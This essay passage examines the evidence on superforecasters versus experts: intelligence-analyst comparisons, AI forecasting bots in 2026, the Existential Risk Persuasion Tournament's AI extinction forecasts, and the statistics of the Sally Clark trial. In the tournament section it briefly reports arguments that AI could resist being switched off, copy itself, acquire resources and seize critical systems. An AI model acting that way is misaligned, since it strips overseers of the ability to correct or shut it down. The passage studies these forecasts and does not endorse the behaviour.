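The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they beat US intelligence analysts by 30 per cent, although the analysts had classified information. It first appeared in November 2013, when the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius published a leaked result from the tournament. Karvetski repeats it as "over 30%". The research usually cited for it is an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, which can't have been Ignatius's source because its data run to May 2014.

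Goldstein and colleagues compared forecasts from the Good Judgment Project with those of a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. The result depended heavily on how the project combined its volunteers' forecasts:

| How the project combined its forecasts | Result against the analysts' market |
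|---|---|
| Best of about twenty algorithms | About 35 per cent better (0.15 against 0.23) |
| The volunteers' own prediction market | About the same |
| Plain average of the volunteers | Notably worse |

IFP puts the volunteers' lead on a fair comparison at 10 per cent, which wasn't statistically significant.

The winning algorithm took recent forecasts from selected volunteers and gave more weight to those with better records, more expertise and better results on psychological tests. It then extremized the combined forecast, which means that it moved the probability towards 0 or 1. One common formula is

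p′ = pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the average forecast and a is a number greater than 1. If three people each say 0.7, their average is 0.7. With a = 2, the extremized forecast is 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84.

A combined forecast of 0.84 can be reasonable even when all three forecasters say 0.7, because they may have different evidence. Suppose each started from even odds and reached 0.7 on separate evidence. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone with all three pieces would reach odds of (7/3)³, about 12.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.93. If all three had relied on the same newspaper article, the right answer would still be 0.7. Forecasters usually share some of their evidence, so the best figure tends to lie between 0.7 and 0.93.

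Extremizing alone can create an edge. If a hundred questions each have an average forecast of 0.7 and the event happens in 85 of them, the plain average scores 0.150 and the extremized one about 0.128, which is 15 per cent better with no new information. If the event happens in only 70, extremizing makes the score worse (0.231 against 0.210). The exponent therefore has to be based on experience with similar forecasts.

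Leech and Yagudin conclude that much of the gap may come from the algorithm, and that the analysts might have closed some of it if somebody had combined their forecasts the same way. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it, because the agencies ran a market and didn't collect forecasts in the form the algorithm needs. Goldstein and colleagues also picked the best algorithm after seeing the scores, though they replied that several others scored within 2 per cent of it.

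The groups differed in other ways. The volunteers received gift cards for a year's work, and the analysts may have given secret information too much weight.

The study didn't test superforecasters separately either. Its winning algorithm combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. In March 2022, Good Judgment confirmed to Yagudin that no pool in the study consisted only of superforecasters. At the time, he knew of no research that compared superforecasters directly with the analysts' market.

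The analysts may not have been specialists on the questions they answered. Christian Ruhl, who has written on forecasting for governments, pointed out in the same discussion that analysts chose their own questions, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble for fun. Some analysts may therefore have been forecasting outside their field, just as the volunteers were, but the details of who answered which questions remain classified.

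### What the other comparisons found

Leech and Yagudin searched for every study that compared forecasters or prediction markets with experts. They were 99 per cent confident that good forecasters beat the public and 95 per cent confident that good forecasters beat simple models, but they found surprisingly little evidence on whether good forecasters beat experts. Most of that evidence had flaws that would have been hard to see from the headline results.

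Stastny and Lehner compared the analysts' market with the agencies' ordinary written reports. Such reports rarely give probabilities, so the researchers asked readers to infer them from each report. The psychologist David Mandel objected that the readers who were better forecasters also inferred more accurate forecasts from the reports. The correlation between the two scores was 0.98, so the study may have measured the readers' forecasting skill more than the accuracy of the reports.

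Another study gathered 152 forecasts from the analysts' market, individual analysts and Intrade, a commercial prediction market. Intrade scored so well that its typical price must have been below 4 per cent or above 96 per cent. Leech and Yagudin suspect the questions were easy or the traders were lucky. They had a similar worry about forecasts of US Supreme Court decisions. In the term studied, the court reversed about 80 per cent of the rulings it reviewed, so anyone who always predicted a reversal would have looked impressive.

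The COVID-19 evidence is mixed too. Researchers Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich surveyed specialists in infectious-disease modelling every week from February to May 2020 and combined their answers. The specialists' short-term predictions varied in accuracy, but the combined forecasts expressed about the right amount of uncertainty. The study did not test generalists for comparison. IFP reports that users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, beat a panel of experts at predicting US cases and deaths. It also warns that researchers making such comparisons often fail to check that both groups were the same size, answered the same questions and updated equally often.

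The fairest comparison came from a project by Johns Hopkins University and the forecasting company Hypermind, which asked health specialists and experienced forecasters 217 questions about infectious diseases. In an unpublished extension of this work, the forecasters were about 3 per cent more accurate than the specialists, but without a margin of error it is hard to tell whether the difference is real. People who were both specialists and experienced forecasters did best. The specialists had all volunteered to make forecasts, so they were probably better at it than the experts a government would normally consult. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on the 38 questions it scored.

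Warren Hatch, who runs Good Judgment, replied to the review that most of the studies it cites didn't include any superforecasters, so they can't show what superforecasters can do. He also said that the best results come from combining forecasters with experts. He is right about the studies, but the same objection weakens the statistic his own company favours. The hypothesis that superforecasters are much better than specialists in the specialists' own field has not been ruled out, mainly because hardly anyone has tested it.

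A tie would still matter for deciding whom to believe. IFP argues that outsiders can find the best forecaster by looking up scores, but usually have to choose an expert by degrees and employer. A policymaker may therefore be choosing between the best forecaster and an average expert. Ruhl sees the main promise of forecasting platforms as identifying which experts to trust.

### When specialists should win

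In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had long studied firefighters and others who make good decisions quickly. They agreed on two conditions: the environment must be regular enough for available cues to help predict what will happen next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with good feedback.

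A regular environment can still contain a lot of chance. Poker is an example, because the cards follow stable odds and a player sees the result of every hand. Long-range political forecasting has neither stable odds nor prompt feedback. Revolutions are rare and differ from one another, and a pundit who predicts one within the next ten years may never have to admit a mistake.

This explains Tetlock's results fairly well. His specialists had spent decades learning a great deal about the past, but their work gave them little practice at prediction. The IARPA tournament gave volunteers some of what the specialists lacked by scoring them on question after question. Scoring can't make politics more regular, but it probably helped the volunteers learn how uncertain to be and how far to trust base rates, which are useful skills in almost any country.

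Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, but specialists can also forecast better because they know something that others don't. From early December 2021, US intelligence described the risk that Russia would invade Ukraine as notable, and later as very high. Metaculus users didn't put the chance above 50 per cent until mid-February. On 18 February, six days before the invasion, forecasters gave only a 15 per cent chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv. Specialists also have an advantage in fields such as research mathematics, where a generalist may not understand the question.

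Specialists are also useful in ways that a Brier score doesn't measure. The superforecaster Michael Story noted that Dominic Cummings, then chief adviser to the British prime minister, valued general explanations of what was happening in the pandemic more than forecasts. Someone deciding whether to close schools needs to know how the virus spreads and what closing them would change. A generalist's record of forecasting whether events will happen by a certain date is weak evidence that she can answer those questions.

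### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, now compete with human generalists at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts of future events with those of superforecasters. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters still outperformed every model. By July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, led by one from a company called Cassi AI.

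The test behind this claim calculates how likely a gap at least as large as the remaining one would be if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. For Cassi's system that probability, the p-value, was 0.41, so a gap that large would be quite ordinary. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind it was between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either.

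The institute last surveyed superforecasters in 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since then. It therefore has to adjust statistically for question difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The company has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but its objection is consistent with the tournament's evidence on teams.

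Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets, but entrants can see the market's price on these questions. An earlier model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that correlated 0.994 with that price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entrants with the prices they had seen. As of 11 August, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of entrants tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so. An entrant could score well on these questions by copying the price, so a good score is poor evidence of the entrant's own judgment.

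Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human baseline by asking ten of its best forecasters, whom it calls Pros, to compete each season. It hides their forecasts from the AI systems, or bots, and compares the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for what actually happened divided by the Pros' probability, so a negative number means that the Pros won. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the series:

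| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 per cent lower than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the difference was about a quarter of one per cent, far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). When Wilson ranked everyone individually, Pros still took the top four places, but they had taken nine of the top ten a season earlier.

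Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest of about fifty questions. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that Metaculus users gave a bot a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer Cup. A bot won it on 5 September, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. With so few questions, luck has a large effect on who wins. But the Cup and the Pros' results together make it hard to maintain that the best humans have a clear lead on short-range questions.

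The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. The new round would settle some of the argument about the old baseline, but less if the superforecasters again work alone.

The bots gather local knowledge as well as applying forecasting skill, so their success doesn't show that skill alone is enough. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, and filters the results before several models make a forecast. It can read far more about the South China Sea in a few minutes than a volunteer could in an evening. The bots and the superforecasters both earned their records on questions about whether something will happen, usually within months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November, accepts that AI systems now equal or beat top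 humans on such questions. But when the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on what would happen if some other event occurred first, they did significantly worse. Policy advice depends on questions of that kind.

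## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: superforecasters and specialists on AI

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about a year. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), where it asked a large group of them about dangers as far off as 2100, including human extinction. It also had them argue with people who study those dangers professionally.

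The organisers knew that the subject was a poor fit for a tournament. A few months before the XPT, two of them, the economist Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that such forecasts take a long time to score and that good short-term substitutes for them are hard to find.

The tournament had 169 participants. Sources differ on the split, but it must have been 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute reverses these numbers, but its own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The others worked on nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

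From June to October 2022, the participants went through four stages. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the combined teams debated again and revised their forecasts. Finally, the teams looked at other teams' forecasts. The participants wrote more than five million words about the 59 questions.

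Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers rewarded accuracy on the short-range questions and gave prizes for good written reasons. For dates after 2030 they used *reciprocal scoring*, in which a participant gives her own forecast and also predicts what the other superforecasters and experts will say. Her score depends on the second answer, so her own probability for 2100 earned her nothing directly.

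### A tenfold gap that discussion did not close

The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These were the median probabilities that AI would cause each one:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
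| Catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters' figure of 1 per cent and the experts' median of 6 per cent are for extinction from any cause, though people sometimes quote them as figures for extinction by AI. The 6 per cent covers experts of every kind, not only AI specialists.

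The specialists do not seem to exaggerate every kind of disaster, since both groups put the risk of extinction from asteroids and other non-human causes at about 0.004 per cent. Karger points out in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that a base rate is easiest to estimate for these risks. The groups also roughly agreed about global warming. They disagreed about events that have never happened, and the gap in percentage points was widest for AI.

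The two groups differed less about whether powerful AI was coming. The specialists' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or transform the world as much, had arrived by 2070. Even on that assumption, the specialists' probability of extinction by 2100 was six times the superforecasters'. It rose from 2 to 6 per cent, while the superforecasters' rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent. The starting figures are lower than those in the table because fewer people answered this survey.

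Much of the rest was about what would happen next. Those who gave low probabilities argued that killing everyone would be logistically very hard, that millions of people live in remote places, and that governments would not hand critical systems to a dangerous machine. Those who gave high probabilities replied that AI might improve itself very quickly, might resist being switched off, and would get control of critical systems because it ran them more efficiently. The two sides also expected very different economic growth. AI specialists gave a 25 per cent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2 or 3 per cent.

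In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument, although persuasive arguments could earn money. They think this would be puzzling if people weighed faint clues about the future as ideal reasoners would. They suggest instead that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more when they run less risk of an embarrassing score. In support of this explanation, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were.

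The format is probably partly to blame. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions. In an account quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he says that many superforecasters took recent AI progress for another round of hype, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Other participants complained of slow replies and hasty notes from anonymous teammates.

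### The AI questions that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. (The higher total presumably counts each date and sub-question separately.) The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* measures the near-tie between superforecasters and specialists. The most and least accurate groups in the XPT were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

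The tournament's individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on such questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there is only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat the trend rule.

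On AI, the two groups did differ. Three of the questions asked how well language models would do on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

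| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

How much better the specialists look on the Olympiad depends on the measure. The two Brier scores, on a single answer, are

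superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95
domain experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84

Both scores are very poor, since a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. The specialists' score is only slightly better because the squared error is close to 1 whenever an event happens that was given a small probability. But the specialists had considered the event nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters had, and that ratio matters more in judging which group understood AI better.

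Suppose a reader initially thinks the two groups are equally likely to be the better guide to AI progress. The Olympiad result alone should shift her odds to 3.7 to 1 in favour of the specialists. The four questions are far from independent, because they all depended on how fast language models would improve in the same three years. If they amount to a single surprise, her odds should be only about 3 to 1. If they were independent, she could multiply the four ratios and get about 65 to 1. The right figure is probably nearer to 3 to 1, so the four results together favour the specialists but don't show that they would do better again on a different kind of question.

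The climate questions are another reason for caution. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air that year. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes and the specialists' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields the specialists expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Some of their advantage on AI may come from a general habit of expecting one's own field to move quickly, and a few questions in two fields can't separate that habit from knowledge of machine learning.

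### From a short-run record to a claim about 2100

The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but so far it hasn't. Across all participants, the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about the various risks by 2100 were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The worried participants forecast about as accurately as everyone else, so their accuracy gives a reader no reason to trust their views on risk more or less than other participants' views. Short-range skill may still matter for judging long-range risk. The participants differed little in accuracy, which makes any correlation hard to detect, and many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI.

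In both groups, the people who best predicted other participants' answers, a measure called reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the superforecasters put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088 per cent, and the top fifth of the AI specialists (only five people) put it at 0.24 per cent. Some evidence suggests that people who score well on this measure are also accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this extends to distant ones. The superforecasters' advantage on this measure came entirely from predicting one another, and they were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' answers. Hadshar suggests that they may know each other's views, since they are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts.

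Waiting for the outcome wouldn't help much either because, as Astral Codex Ten notes, survival to 2100 would hardly distinguish a 3 per cent forecast of extinction from a 0.4 per cent one. The first forecaster gives humanity a 97 per cent chance of surviving and the second 99.6 per cent, so a reader who saw humanity survive should raise her odds in favour of the second by less than 3 per cent.

Nobody can check a superforecaster's calibration at such low probabilities from the usual records either. Karger says that most of the evidence on good forecasting comes from questions where the true probability is between 20 and 80 per cent. If she gave each of 300 separate events a 0.38 per cent chance, about one would happen if she was right, and about nine if the true rate were 3 per cent. A test would need hundreds of questions about events this unlikely.

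Estimates of very small probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* notes that when members of the public gave the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, rather than as a percentage, their estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was likely to be smaller for specialists, who mostly had settled views, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is reasonable, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the gap between 0.38 and 3 per cent.

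### What the two sides were disagreeing about

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with a smaller study of AI risk alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The study brought together eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other members of the effective altruism movement had recommended the specialists. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many regard AI as a leading danger. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, their forecasts do not represent the views of superforecasters or specialists in general.

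The two groups spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The sceptics had little to do with that fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

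Misunderstanding explains little of this disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants therefore looked for *cruxes*, events by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

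The sceptics' answers show why this is so little. They gave the METR finding about a 1 per cent chance. If it did happen, they would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe roughly tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but would still be nearly 20 percentage points below the other side.

According to the institute, most of the disagreement is about what will happen after 2030. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance, and the concerned group 88 per cent, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

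The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. This question also counted outcomes short of extinction, such as the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being. Because the institute had changed the time span and the outcome together, one can't tell how much of the agreement comes from each, or whether the two groups disagree only about timing.

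The two groups' particular disputes reflected different choices of comparison class. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. Training can teach forecasters to start from a comparison class, but on a question like this one, the answer depends largely on which class they choose.

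### The panel since 2025

Both of these studies are now old by the standards of AI. The institute's newer project, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month for three years. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the respondents were 58 superforecasters, 1,022 members of the public and 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. That is a much wider range of experts than the XPT had on AI, although most of them don't build AI systems.

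The fourth wave addressed an argument from the XPT that AI might improve itself very quickly. Some experts expect capabilities to explode as AI improves AI development. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the questions to collect forecasts about that mechanism, according to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The questions covered AI research, technology companies' valuations and hiring, and the construction of very large computing facilities.

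In 2022, superforecasters and specialists differed by only 14 years on when advanced AI would arrive, but almost eightfold on the probability of extinction. If superforecasters expect AI to speed up its own development much less than specialists do, that would partly explain the larger gap on extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth wave, in which the panel predicted when AGI would arrive and how quickly AI would progress on METR's measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. For the first time, the panel also returned to a question from its first wave, held in the summer of 2025. Repeating a question can show whether new evidence about AI changes more minds than argument did in the XPT.

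### Whom to trust when there is no precedent

The case for trusting the superforecasters is that they know how often dramatic predictions fail. Sceptics in the XPT pointed to 75 years of disappointed hopes for AI and to the internet, which had done less for economic growth than people predicted. People without the superforecasters' discipline can easily mistake a vivid story for a probable one. But superforecasters earned their title in tournaments with questions about elections, prices and protests over a year or two, where it is often right to expect little change. Selecting them this way may have favoured a habit of expecting little change, which fails when something new happens. Their forecasts on the four AI questions seem to have failed for this reason.

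The case for the specialists is that when there are no past cases to go on, forecasters have to reason about how the outcome would happen, and specialists know more about that. But whether AI will exterminate humanity is an extreme example of what Ballantyne calls a hybridized question, and knowing how engineers train a language model provides only part of the evidence. The rest concerns weapons, disease, the resilience of remote populations and the behaviour of governments, and machine-learning researchers are also outsiders in those fields.

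The XPT's specialists may also have known little about machine learning. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in it, though he met only a small fraction of the participants, and he thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he dealt with. The experts were also largely self-selected. About 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, according to a passage of the tournament report quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. A commenter there adds that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, against 19 per cent of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

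A better sample of specialists wouldn't remove the problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading about AI safety may make experts worry more, or those who already worry may be more likely to read about it. We can't tell which from the survey, and the answer determines whether "specialist" should mean someone who builds AI or someone who studies its dangers.

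The specialists' forecasts of the pace of AI progress deserve somewhat more weight than the superforecasters', based on one set of correlated results. Neither group has a track record that would justify preferring its estimate of the probability of extinction. Averaging the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent and the specialists' 3 per cent would not help, because the average would have no track record either.

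More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1 per cent and domain experts 9 per cent. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters only slightly, by 0.99 to 0.91. Either result will be evidence about how well the two groups forecast AI progress rather than risk.

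Some decisions don't depend on which group is right. The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 extra researchers, among risks to humanity. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. The one exception came in the survey after the tournament, when superforecasters imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks and put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

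## Statisticians and methodologists correcting other fields

In November 1999 a jury in Chester convicted Sally Clark, an English solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons. Christopher had died in 1996 at 11 weeks old, and Harry about a year later at 8 weeks. The paediatrician Sir Roy Meadow, an expert witness for the prosecution, told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. A cot death, or sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), is an infant death that remains unexplained after a thorough investigation.

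Meadow was a paediatrician who used probability without being an expert in it. The statisticians who corrected him were outside their own expertise on how Clark's sons died, because that is mostly a medical question.

### Squaring 1 in 8,543

Meadow started from a cot-death rate of 1 in 8,543, which came from a study of about 470,000 births in five regions of England. *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, which Philip Dawid wrote for Clark's appeal, traces the figure to a table of rates for families with different numbers of risk factors. The factors were a smoker in the household, no wage-earner, and a mother under 27 who already had a child. The 1 in 8,543 rate was for families with none of these, like the Clarks. Meadow multiplied 8,543 by itself and got about 73 million.

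The rule for two deaths is

P(two cot deaths) = P(first) × P(second, given the first)

Squaring is correct only if a first death doesn't change the probability of a second. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected that nobody at the trial had justified this assumption, and that unknown genetic or environmental factors might make a second death in the same family much more likely. Stephen Watkins, a director of public health rather than a professional statistician, had already criticised the figure in *Conviction by mathematical error?* (2000), within two months of the verdict.

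Even a correct figure would have been easy to misread. It would give the chance, before any children were born, that a family like the Clarks would lose two babies to cot death. Some newspapers reported the trial figure as the chance that the Clark deaths were accidental, a mistake statisticians call the prosecutor's fallacy. That reading is wrong because every explanation for two such deaths, including murder, is very unlikely in advance.

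Dawid used a parody to show the flaw in the prosecution's reasoning. Of the 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, the authorities later classified 14 as murdered in their first year. Squaring that rate gives a chance of about 1 in 2.15 billion that two babies in one family would both be murdered. The prosecution's reasoning would therefore rule out murder even more firmly than cot death.

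The probability of murder depends on how it compares with cot death as an explanation. Dawid imagined 150 million families like the Clarks, of which 30 lose two babies to cot death and 10 lose two to murder. If all we know about a family is that it is one of those 40, the probability of murder is 0.25. If the medical evidence doctors found was five times as likely after murder as after cot death, the odds of murder rise from 1:3 to 5:3, and the probability rises to 0.625.

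Dawid stressed that he had invented these numbers, "lest it seem that I am trespassing where I have no expertise". He vouched for the form of the calculation and left the inputs to people who knew about infant deaths. Ballantyne recommends that outsiders make conditional claims of this kind.

### Putting real numbers into the comparison

Ray Hill, a mathematician at Salford University, tried to estimate the inputs. Leaving out the medical evidence, the comparison is

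P(two cot deaths) ÷ P(two murders) = [P(S) ÷ P(M)] × [P(second S, given a first) ÷ P(second M, given a first)]

where S is a cot death and M a murder. Hill put an infant's chance of being a homicide victim at about 1 in 21,700, according to Cosmos, which made a single cot death about 17 times as likely as a single murder. In 2004 he concluded that two cot deaths were between 4.5 and 9 times as likely as two murders. The mathematics writer Helen Joyce (2002), in *Beyond reasonable doubt*, had used his earlier figures and rougher assumptions to get a ratio of about 2 to 1.

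The philosopher Neven Sesardic (2007), in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?*, put different numbers into the same equation and got the opposite answer. He assumed that 10 per cent of recorded cot deaths are undetected murders, which more than doubles the number of murders because recorded cot deaths are much more common than recorded murders. He also thought Hill had badly underestimated the risk to a baby living with a parent who has already killed one child. Hill had put it below 1 per cent, and Sesardic adopted Joyce's assumption of 10 per cent.

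| Source of the inputs | One cot death : one murder | Chance of a second cot death | Chance of a second murder | Two cot deaths : two murders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joyce | 17 : 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | about 2 : 1 |
| Sesardic, if the deaths are independent | 5.6 : 1 | 1 in 1,450 | 1 in 10 | about 1 : 25 |
| Sesardic, if a first death makes a second four times as likely | 5.6 : 1 | 1 in 360 | 1 in 10 | about 1 : 6.5 |

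Joyce and Sesardic agree about the probability theory. They get opposite results because they disagree about how often a second cot death follows a first and about how many recorded cot deaths are smotherings that pathologists missed. A statistician can help design a study of either question but can't answer it from Bayes's theorem alone.

The independence assumption also explains less of Meadow's error than people often think. Joyce estimated the chance of two cot deaths in a family at about 1 in 130,000, which is 560 times Meadow's figure. Dropping independence accounts for a factor of 13. The remaining factor of 43 comes from using the rate for all families, 1 in 1,303, instead of the rate for low-risk ones. Either choice is defensible, but anyone who uses low-risk families for cot death must use them for murder too. Joyce complained that the prosecution used the Clarks' affluence to argue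 that cot death was less likely but ignored that it also made murder less likely. Sesardic couldn't find a reliable murder rate for such families, so he used the general population for both.

In a later publication, Dawid counted seven infant homicides in England and Wales in 1997. Sesardic checked the source and found 17 more deaths under a separate code for suspected cases, most of which officials eventually reclassify as homicide. Police records showed 33 infant homicides. Dawid was an eminent statistician, but he apparently didn't know how the people who compile mortality tables use their codes.

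### Were the statisticians trespassing?

Sesardic accuses the Royal Statistical Society of straying into paediatrics when it claimed "very strong a priori reasons" for thinking that cot deaths in a family were not independent. Independence is an empirical question. He quotes the American Academy of Pediatrics and several leading researchers who doubted that siblings faced a higher risk. Bereaved parents might also take more care of the next baby, which would lower that risk. Meadow had written in 1997 that there was no reason to expect recurrence within a family.

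This criticism is fair for part of the Society's statement. The Society needed only probability theory and the trial record to say that nobody had justified the figure of 1 in 73 million. But it also said that the error was likely to be very large and in a particular direction, which required data on infant deaths.

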